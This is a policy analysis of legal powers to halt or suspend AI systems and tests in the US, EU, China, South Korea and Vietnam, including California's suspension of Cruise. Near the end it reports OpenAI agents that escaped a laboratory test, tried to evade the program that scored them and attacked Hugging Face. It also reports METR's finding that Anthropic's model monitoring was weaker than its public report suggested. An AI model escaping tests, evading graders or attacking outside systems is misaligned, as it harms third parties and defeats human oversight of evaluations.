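The agency's approach has changed since it issued these orders. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and agencies then had to review the actions they had taken under it (DiResta 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told the FTC to reconsider its past orders. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC decided that the alleged conduct did not break the law and that the order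 burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. An analysis on Mondaq found that the agency had reopened and cancelled an order on its own initiative only once or twice in two decades, and that it had largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do.

Deletion orders remain available but have fallen out of favour. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called them "the more extreme measures" and said that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem", Law360 reported. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had shared users' photos and locations with an unrelated company despite its privacy promises, and both companies agreed to stop the alleged deception.

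The FTC still acts against false claims about AI. In 2025 it ordered Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, to stop advertising 98% accuracy without evidence. Cato cites reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI over an incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

The Workado order shows how the FTC could act against the hiring company. The FTC treats a factual claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it when it made the claim. Having no contract for the broker's profiles is not in itself unfair or deceptive, but if the company claimed on its website that it had lawfully sourced every profile, or that independent tests had found no bias, it would need evidence for the claim. If it had none, a typical order would make it withdraw the claim, but employers could go on using the tool.

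### The government's own use of AI

A government can stop using a product much more freely than it can stop others from using it. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

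Courts can limit this power. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations in August because it violated Anthropic's rights under the First and Fifth Amendments. In September an appeals court upheld the other, so the department can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

Neither measure concerned data. The federal rules on data are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This normally includes systems that screen job applicants. Agencies must test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who operate them, and give people a way to appeal. They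 must safely stop any use that does not meet these minimum practices.

Suppose a federal agency used the hiring tool to rank its own applicants. Its impact assessment must consider the quality of the relevant data and whether the data suits the tool's purpose. The agency could hardly do that properly for the 300,000 profiles. But the memorandum does not require full provenance, and it allows for vendors sometimes withholding data. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the answers. The agency could run matching CVs for men and women through the tool, find no difference in the results, and conclude that it had done enough.

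This is a sensible way to check behaviour, but it means missing data records alone will rarely stop a system. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum also exempts limited pilot projects.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. They had to be ready to report to OMB, but the memorandum did not require them to announce which systems they had stopped or publish the test records for those they kept. The public therefore depends largely on the agencies' annual lists of AI uses, which describe systems without showing whether the evidence for them is sound. OMB also has no power over private companies, so a halt by one agency would not affect the hiring company's other customers.

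### State and city laws

States have been much more active than Congress. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports more than 1,800 AI-related bills in state legislatures by July 2026. The two best-known laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If a company blacks out part of a published document,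 it must keep the full version for five years, which is useful for any later review, but the law does not require it to keep the raw transcripts of its tests.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026, which is about $1 million every 11 minutes. The law does not let any official suspend a model, even if its developer cannot produce the tests described in its own report.

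New York came closer to creating such a power. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban on release and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine them.

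Under a separate California law, AB 2013, developers of generative AI have had to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets since January 2026, including the sources or owners and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law would apply to the language model underneath the hiring tool. It has no provision for developers who do not know these details, and it creates no power to halt the model.

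Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, the attorney general can demand a description of the data used to train an AI system and of the measures used to evaluate it. If a company breaks the law and does not correct the breach within 60 days, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. State agencies can then suspend any professional licence the company holds, if the attorney general recommends it. But the law mostly bans AI that someone builds or uses with harmful intent, such as to discriminate unlawfully, so a company does not violate it by losing a broker's contract.

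New York City's Local Law 144 would restrict the hiring company most. It prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Using a tool without this audit is itself unlawful, so the city does not have to prove that the tool discriminates. The city can fine employers for each day of use and ask a court to enforce the rule. An employer can resume using the tool as soon as it has a valid audit.

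The law's weak point is detecting violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had checked 32 employers and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same employers. The law also does not cover where training data came from, so a tool trained on 300,000 untraceable profiles can pass.

### Insurance regulators

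Insurance is different because state regulators already control what insurers charge. State laws generally prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In some states an insurer needs approval before it can use a new rate. In others it can file the rate and start charging it, and the regulator can object later.

California's rules for car and home insurance come very close to a suspension pending a data review. An insurer must get approval before changing its rates and must prove that the new rates are justified. Suppose a car insurer proposes rates based on a model trained on 900,000 driving records, a third of them from a broker that has closed. If the insurer cannot justify the rates without those records, the regulator can reject them, and the insurer keeps charging its old rates. The regulator does not have to show that the model harmed anyone. The insurer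 can file again once it has better evidence or retrains the model without the doubtful records.

Insurers also use models to decide whom to cover, which claims to pay and which claims look fraudulent. Regulators have less direct control over these uses. They usually have to allege an unfair practice, give the insurer notice and hold a hearing before they can order it to stop. A model that wrongly flags claims as fraud could stay in use for months during this process.

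State insurance regulators have made it easier to see insurers' records of the data behind their AI. In December 2023 their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have since issued. It tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI and warns them that an examiner may ask about the lineage, quality and suitability of their data, including data from outside vendors. The bulletin is guidance and creates no new rules, so if an insurer has no answer, the regulator has to rely on its existing powers over rates and unfair practices.

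Colorado and New York go further. Colorado requires life, car and health insurers to document how they govern outside data and the models built on it, and an insurer that cannot attest to compliance must submit a plan to correct the problem. New York's insurance regulator told insurers in 2024 not to use outside data or AI to price or underwrite policies unless they can establish that it does not rely on protected characteristics such as race. Insurers must establish this themselves and cannot simply repeat a vendor's assurance that a model is fair. New York's instruction is guidance on existing law, so the regulator would have to bring a case under that law to stop an insurer that ignored it.

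## What halt powers do China, Korea and Vietnam have?

Chinese regulators can suspend a public generative AI service if its provider cannot account for its training data and does not fix the problem. South Korea and Vietnam have no halt power aimed at missing data records. In South Korea, a minister can order a company to end a breach of its documentation duties, which may require it to stop offering the system. Vietnam's authorities can suspend a system after a serious incident. They can also suspend a system that is older than the law if it risks causing serious harm. None of these laws sets out how a halt ends. Chinese regulators removed thousands of AI products in 2026, but their published results do not show whether missing data records led to any removals.

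### Perez's survey of halt provisions

Perez found a binding requirement to stop something in seven AI instruments. Two are from China, two from South Korea and one from Vietnam. The other two are the EU AI Act and a California law that requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled labels marking content as AI-generated.

The survey covers laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban certain outputs, such as deepfakes.

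Seven out of forty understates how common halt powers are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, all aimed at the same problem, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28. The survey also excludes data protection and export-control law, which authorities used to halt ChatGPT in Italy and Anthropic's models in the United States, respectively. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which used a different method, also found large gaps. Fewer than 30% of 24 countries have fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment, or for governing data and the AI supply chain.

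Perez finds that none of the forty instruments fully covers the terms for resuming a system or what a company must preserve when it stops one. Preservation matters for a data review because a company that shuts down its servers in a hurry may destroy the logs reviewers need.

The table shows the main powers in the three countries.

| Power | Who decides | What must happen first | Are missing data records enough? |
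|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures, Article 21 | The regulators responsible for the service | The provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | Yes, if the provider does not correct the problem |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act, Article 40 | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach | Only if their absence breaches a documentation duty |
| South Korea, emergency shutdown, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No |
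| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | The competent state agency | A serious incident | No |
| Vietnam, AI law, Article 35 | The state authority in charge of AI | The authority finds that an older system risks causing serious harm | Probably not |

### China's power to suspend a service

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so regulators cannot use them to stop work inside a laboratory.

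The hiring tool ranks applicants for employers, so it probably falls outside these rules. But if the company also trained a public chatbot on the same 900,000 profiles to help people write their CVs, Article 7 would require it to use lawfully sourced data and to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Under Article 19, it would have to explain the sources of its training data when regulators inspect the service. It could not do this for the broker's 300,000 profiles, so it would probably be in breach even if nobody could show that the broker obtained them unlawfully.

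Article 21 requires regulators to first apply the penalties in existing laws, including the laws on data security and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they must order it to suspend the service.

The company cannot recover the broker's paperwork, but it can drop the profiles and retrain the chatbot. If it declined, regulators could fairly treat that as a refusal. The outcome is less clear if the company agrees to retrain but needs four months, because the Measures do not define a refusal or a serious case. They also do not specify how long a suspension lasts, who reviews it or what the company must show to end it. Presumably the company would have to correct the breach, but no provision requires the regulator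 to then lift the order.

Several bodies could make the decision. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other departments, and each enforces them within its own field. For services based abroad, Article 20 has the CAC ask other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking access. The article does not require them to give the provider a deadline to correct the breach first.

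Newer rules have covered human-like interactive AI, such as companion chatbots, since 15 July 2026. Regulators can make a provider suspend new registrations while it corrects a breach, and can order it to stop the service if it refuses. Suspending registrations would suit a case of missing records, since it limits how many people are exposed to the system without cutting off existing users. The rules also partly address preservation by requiring a provider that limits or stops its service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.

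### China's numerical checks on training data

Technical standards specify the records that Chinese companies need. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by the national standards committee for cybersecurity and often cited as TC260-003, sets three numerical checks on the data:

- **Each source:** The company must assess a source before collecting from it and check the data again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it cannot use the source.
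- **Manual check:** People examine at least 4,000 items chosen at random from all the training data, and at least 96% must pass.
- **Automated check:** Keyword searches and classifiers examine at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy.

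For the company's 900,000 profiles, at most 160 of the 4,000 items checked manually and 1,800 of the 90,000 checked automatically could fail. These overall limits are stricter than the limit for each source. If every source had exactly 5% bad content, about 200 of the 4,000 items would fail, and the company would have to filter the data before training. The manual sample is large enough to detect this, because data with 5% bad content would pass by luck less than 1% of the time.

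These checks measure content, so the broker's profiles would probably pass easily. Career histories rarely contain incitement to subversion, and a person reading a CV cannot tell whether its owner agreed to the sale. The profiles would instead fail on paperwork, because the same document requires a company that buys data to have a valid contract and the seller's commitments about the data's source, quality and security, with supporting material. If the seller cannot provide the commitments and material, the company must not use the data.

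The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps all three thresholds but applies the two sampling checks separately to each type of data, such as text or images. It moves the 96% and 98% pass rates to an appendix of reference methods but keeps the 5% limit and the paperwork rules in the main text.

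Under the appendix, assessors also examine at least 10% of a company's data purchase records, looking for the contract, the seller's commitments and proof that the company reviewed them. For data the company collected itself, they check at least 1,000 items for collection records such as timestamps and sources. One missing record in either sample makes the company non-compliant.

This test is strict, but it can miss small gaps. If one in every 1,000 self-collected items had no record, a sample of 1,000 would miss the problem about 37% of the time. The check on purchases has a bigger weakness because assessors draw their sample from the purchase records. If the hiring company has no record of buying the broker's profiles, the purchase cannot appear in the sample. Assessors would find it only by comparing the purchase records with a list of the data that went into the model.

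Neither the 2024 document nor the 2025 standard gives anyone the power to halt a service. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires companies to file with the regulator if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and companies use the two documents to assess their services for that filing. Under the 2024 document, a company can carry out the assessment itself, with senior managers signing the report. If the service fails an item, the company explains why and describes how it plans to comply. Missing records are therefore more likely to complicate a filing than to trigger a suspension. The Georgetown University researchers who published the English translation of the 2025 standard say it is unclear how enforceable its stricter rules are, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

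### What Chinese regulators have stopped

In 2025, Chinese regulators mostly penalised companies for unsafe content and failure to file, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the year's AI governance. The CAC also ran a campaign against AI misuse that year, and the first phase included checks on how companies managed their training data.

In April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. Its first phase covered unregistered models, unsafe training data and data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change what a model does (HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*). During that phase, authorities removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). They also took down nine illegal open-source datasets.

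The CAC did not publish how many of the 14,000 products it removed because of their training data. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), it had also dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September, but that part of the campaign targeted content such as false information and impersonation.

Chinese regulators have often started with milder measures than suspension. The internet regulator in Wuxi summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluation, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that three platforms received inquiries, warnings and correction orders for breaking the rules on labelling AI content.

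The police have looked at data records more directly. On 6 December 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported on its inspections of registered AI models and services that year. It found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies (Global Times, *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*, 2026). One leading developer had left the qualifications and training of its data labellers entirely to suppliers.

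The bureau named untraceable data sources as one of the most common weaknesses, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). It also warned that if a company cannot prove it has carried out a policy, inspectors may treat the policy as evidence of mismanagement.

The 60% figure combines three kinds of problem, so the share of companies with untraceable data is unknown. The bureau's published findings do not mention any suspension. By the end of October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed their filings. If 60% of them had data problems, suspending them all would halt about 750 services, so regulators would have a practical reason to choose a much less disruptive measure, such as a deadline for correcting the records.

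### South Korea's order to end a violation

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT can demand data from a company or send investigators if someone complains or the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties. If the investigation confirms a breach, the minister can order the company to "cease or correct" it. A company that disobeys faces an administrative fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large developer could easily afford.

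Missing records can start this process if the company had a duty to keep them. The Act puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes tools that assess job applicants. The hiring company would have to manage risks, assign people to oversee the tool and keep documents showing what it did to make the tool safe and reliable. It would also need a plan for explaining the tool's results, including an overview of the training data as far as technically possible.

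The company could probably write a truthful overview saying it bought 300,000 profiles from a broker. An overview requires much less than the full provenance of each batch, so the missing contract alone might not breach South Korea's Act. The company would be in a weaker position if it had lost its bias test records, because it might then have no documents to show that it had made the tool reliable. The Act therefore seems better suited to cases where test records are missing, while China's rules are much more specific about where training data came from.

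Even if the minister found a breach, the obvious order would be to complete the documentation. Perez counts Article 40 as a halt power because a company may have to stop offering its system until it has the required measures in place. But the minister can issue the order only after an investigation, and the order is directed at the violation. It should end once the company corrects the violation, though Article 40 does not specify how the company proves this or how quickly the minister must respond.

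An older Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, has provided for an emergency shutdown since 2020. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate it if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Missing data records alone cannot meet the imminent harm test, and the article does not cover restarting the system.

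Perez doubts that the shutdown would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no dedicated institution behind it. One advantage of this arrangement is that the health ministry could act on a dangerous medical system without waiting for the science ministry. A further weakness is that the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function. The new AI Act mentions the function only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it, so an agency might order a shutdown that the company has no quick way to carry out.

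Neither law was behind DeepSeek's withdrawal of its app in South Korea, which followed a recommendation from the data protection authority.

### Vietnam's power to suspend, recall or reassess

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is the clearest about who must stop what, according to Perez. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Organisations and people who use the system must record and report the incident. The competent state agency can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary", even if the company is already acting.

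The agency can use Article 12 only after a serious incident, so a company's loss of its data records is not enough. After an incident, missing records could make a suspension much easier to justify. If a hospital's AI system recommended a fatal dose and the developer had no record of its safety tests, the agency could suspend the system and order a reassessment. Together, these measures would amount to a suspension pending a data review. But the article does not connect them, so a good result in the reassessment would not automatically end the suspension.

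Article 35 covers systems that were already running when the law took effect. They have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authority can request the suspension or termination of a system if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm. The authority does not have to wait for an incident or prove a breach.

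The article does not specify what evidence the authority needs, so the authority could consider missing records. As in the EU, a missing contract for the hiring tool's data would be weak evidence of risk. Missing safety tests for the hospital system would be more relevant, though the authority would still need some reason to expect serious harm.

These provisions can treat similar systems differently. The authority could stop the hospital system because of the risk if it went into use in February 2026. If it went into use in April, it would have to comply with the law at once, but under Article 12 the authority could stop it only after a serious incident. The power over older systems is temporary, and Perez found no equivalent power to stop newer ones because of risk alone.

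A national portal receives incident reports and publishes information about AI systems, their conformity assessments and sanctions. It does not publish the reports, so the public may learn of a company's penalty without seeing the evidence behind it.

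## Can a regulator stop a developer's own safety tests?

A regulator can stop tests that a developer runs on members of the public, but can rarely stop the developer's laboratory tests. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can suspend a real-world test without first giving the developer time to fix the problem. California used a similar power against the driverless-car company Cruise in 2023. The AI Act does not apply to laboratory tests before release, and no US federal law lets an agency halt them because the records are poor. This limit is mostly sensible, because a regulator that doubts a laboratory result can ignore it or have someone repeat the test. The main exception is a test that could itself hurt people outside the laboratory.

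### Tests in the laboratory

Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act's scope "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. If the hiring company tests a new version of its tool on old CVs in its own office, a market surveillance authority cannot use the Act to stop the test, even if the company keeps no record of the results.

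The exclusion ends when a system is put into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". The hiring company therefore could not claim the exclusion while using the new version to rank its own job applicants. Other EU laws still apply during excluded tests. If the old CVs contain personal data that the company has no right to use, a data protection authority can order it to stop using them, which may end the test.

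A provider of a high-risk system must include its laboratory test reports in the technical documentation, so authorities can read them later. But by then the tests are over and the product is on sale, so an authority that finds the records unreliable can act only against the product.

### Tests on the public

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The *EU AI Act* defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The test does not count as putting the system on the market if the company meets all the Act's conditions for it.

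Article 60 sets the conditions for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the main ones are:

- The company sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which must approve it. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law has no such rule.
- The company registers the test and receives an EU-wide identification number for it.
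- The test lasts no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- The participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and ask the company to delete their data.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and the company can reverse or disregard whatever the system decides.

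Article 61 requires the company to tell participants about the test's purpose, its length and their rights before they agree. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy. Law enforcement tests are exempt where asking for consent might make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people involved, and the company must delete those people's data afterwards.

Applicants may agree to a hiring test only because they fear losing the job. Under the Act, withdrawing must not harm them, but they have little way of checking this, and a signed form does not prove that they chose freely.

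The July 2026 amendment added separate rules for AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, each member state can choose whether to allow real-world tests of these systems. If it does, the company and the authority must agree on a testing plan, and the authority's silence does not count as agreement. Article 60a also omits the condition that the company can reverse the system's decisions, presumably because some decisions, such as a car's decision to brake, cannot be reversed.

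### When an authority can suspend a real-world test

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76* gives two grounds for stepping in. The authority may have learned of a serious incident, or it may have "other grounds for considering" that the company does not meet the conditions in Articles 60 and 61. It can then suspend or end the test in its own country, or order the company to change any part of it.

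This power is much easier to use than the powers over products on sale. The authority does not have to suspect a risk, and Article 76 does not require it to set a deadline for correcting the fault first. It would probably still have to give the company the usual hearing before acting, unless the case is urgent.

The decision must state the grounds and how the company can challenge it. The authority must also explain the grounds to authorities in other countries where the company has tested the system, which can reach their own decisions. Article 76 does not limit how long a suspension can last or specify what ends it. It is also unclear whether time under suspension counts toward the test's six-month limit. If it does, the test could expire during a long data review without any decision to end it.

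Article 76 has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities will probably rarely need it for hiring tools before December 2027, when the rules for these high-risk systems take effect. Until then, a company can sell such a tool without meeting those rules, so it has no reason to apply for permission to test it.

### A missing consent record or testing plan

Suppose that in spring 2028 the hiring company tests a retrained version of its tool on 2,000 people applying for jobs at a supermarket chain. An inspector arrives unannounced, as Article 60 allows, and asks for the consent records. The company finds 1,700 and cannot account for the other 300.

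The authority has grounds to suspend the test, since the company cannot show that these 300 people agreed to it. But it could order the company to drop them, delete their data and continue with the remaining 85%. That order would be more proportionate unless the missing records follow a pattern. If most of the 300 were older applicants who filled in a paper form, dropping them could hide the bias the company is testing for.

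A missing testing plan is more serious because the authority never had anything to approve. The test also loses its legal protection, since real-world testing counts as a market release unless the company meets all the conditions. The authority could therefore treat the tool as a high-risk system already in service, with all the duties that apply to one.

Losing the training data records would not have the same effect. A testing plan must cover the objectives, methods, participants, duration and monitoring of the test, but not the origin of the data behind the system. The company could run a fully documented test of a tool it had trained on the broker's 300,000 untraceable profiles. The authority could object when it reviews the plan, if it gives reasons, but in countries where silence counts as approval it has only 30 days to notice the problem.

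### Tests in a regulatory sandbox

A company can also test its system in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI under an agreed plan. Member states must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

Article 57(11) lets the authority suspend the testing, or the company's participation in the sandbox, temporarily or permanently if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must inform the AI Office if it does so. Missing records do not meet this standard on their own, though the authority could argue that an unmeasured risk cannot be reduced. If the sandbox includes a real-world test, the authority must also check that the test meets the Article 60 conditions, so a missing consent record would still matter.

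The sandbox is a big help to a later data review because the authority writes an exit report on the tests and their results, which gives other authorities a record that the company did not write. But some of the underlying evidence is lost. A company that reuses personal data in a sandbox under Article 59 must delete the data once it leaves or the retention period ends, and need only keep the processing logs while it takes part. It must keep a detailed description of the training and testing together with the results, but a reviewer who doubted them could not rerun the test on the same data.

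### How California stopped Cruise's tests

California requires separate permits to test driverless cars on public roads and to offer them to the public. In October 2023, Cruise, which General Motors owned, held both and had about 150 robotaxis in San Francisco.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman at a crossing and fled. She fell into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

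On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended both permits with immediate effect. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit, the day after the accident Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another agency, requested the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Its grounds for the suspension were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It added that the omission had hindered its evaluation of the cars.

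The accident happened under the deployment permit, so the California DMV had to explain why it was also stopping driverless tests. The DMV reasoned in its second order that the test cars might react to a pedestrian in the same way, and that they posed an unreasonable risk "until the department can make a determination" about their safety. This was very close to a suspension pending a data review, though the DMV also had a pedestrian's injury and a video as evidence.

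The California DMV's suspension still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver, a person in the car who can take over (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could therefore keep collecting data on its software with much less danger to the public. CalMatters (2023) reported that the state's utilities commission, which regulates passenger service in robotaxis, separately barred Cruise from carrying passengers even with a safety driver.

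Cruise disputed the DMV's account. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the company had shown officials the complete video several times on 3 October. The California Highway Patrol, which had also been at the meeting, backed the DMV.

A federal case suggests how both sides could have believed their own version. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says that Cruise employees tried to show the full video to the federal road safety agency the same morning, but a technical problem kept the part with the dragging from playing. Something similar may have happened in the meeting with the DMV. But the employees also left the dragging out of their spoken summary to the federal agency, and the company left it out of its written report. Cruise gave the agency the full video that day but never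 corrected the report. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV's orders would last until Cruise showed that it had corrected "the deficiencies that caused the suspension". The DMV said it had told Cruise how to get the permits back, but did not list the steps in its public statement. Cruise had five days to request a hearing about the deployment permit and 60 days to request one about the testing permit. The DMV had to hold the deployment hearing within 21 days. Neither request would pause the suspension.

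Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise suspended its entire driverless fleet within days, including cars in other states, where the DMV had no power. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the temporary order in effect ended Cruise's driverless service in California.

### California's rules since April 2026

California rewrote its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The California DMV's new deployment rules separate three situations that a data review might uncover:

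- **The company gave incorrect or misleading information, or did not properly answer a request for information.** The DMV can suspend the permit after 30 days' written notice.
- **The company misrepresented safety information.** The DMV can suspend the permit immediately, as it can when the vehicles pose an imminent hazard.
- **The problem does not justify a suspension.** The DMV can reduce the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or require a person on board.

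A company that admitted to losing its test records would probably be in the first group, because it could not answer the DMV's request as specified. It would have a month to reconstruct the records before the suspension took effect. If it wanted a hearing before then, it would have to ask within ten days of receiving the order. If a company hid the loss, the DMV could take its cars off the road the same day. This is a good way to treat missing evidence because it rewards companies for admitting a gap.

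Under the rules, the DMV also "shall lift" an order once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies. The AI Act imposes no such express duty. However, the DMV alone decides when it is satisfied, and the official who runs any hearing comes from its own staff.

Companies now have to submit a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument covering at least 14 areas. Covington expects the DMV to assess the substance of these cases, possibly with outside experts (*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The DMV can also revoke a testing permit if the tests pose an unreasonable risk, a term the rules do not define. The Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court.

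A company developing autonomous vehicles in California cannot avoid the risk of a suspension by testing less, because the state requires testing before deployment. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy a light vehicle. For heavy vehicles, each stage is 500,000 miles.

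### Laboratory tests of frontier models

The developer of a frontier model does not need a permit to test it on its own computers. Even if the European Commission had a model withdrawn from the EU market, the developer could keep testing it in its laboratory.

The US government came closest to interrupting a developer's own safety tests in June 2026, apparently without intending to. Its export-control letter meant that Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence even to test or repair Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

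Laboratory tests can harm outsiders. Perez describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of such a test and were trying to evade the program that scored them. Such an escape probably does not turn a laboratory test into real-world testing under the AI Act, because the developer never meant to test the system for its intended purpose on the public. An authority could investigate the harm under other laws, but it could not use Article 76 to stop the next test.

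Regulators also know little about what happens in these laboratories. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

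Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who saw only the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly. California officials are likely to be in that position, because SB 53 does not require developers to hand over their raw test records.

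METR's doubts are a reason to run more tests and give outsiders access to the evidence that companies withhold, rather than to stop Anthropic's tests.

### Pauses that developers chose

Developers have paused some of their own work in 2026, but not their safety tests. In a 30 November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

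Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

These pauses are voluntary, so the company that announces one can also end it, and no regulator decides whether it has achieved its purpose. Outside evaluators could make companies' promises to pause easier to check. Perez reports that in September Amodei proposed placing these evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

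### Three responses to bad test records

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave useful answers to ten of 500 questions about making a dangerous virus, but the developer has lost 200 of the transcripts. A regulator could stop the tests, disregard the result or have the developer repeat the test under supervision.

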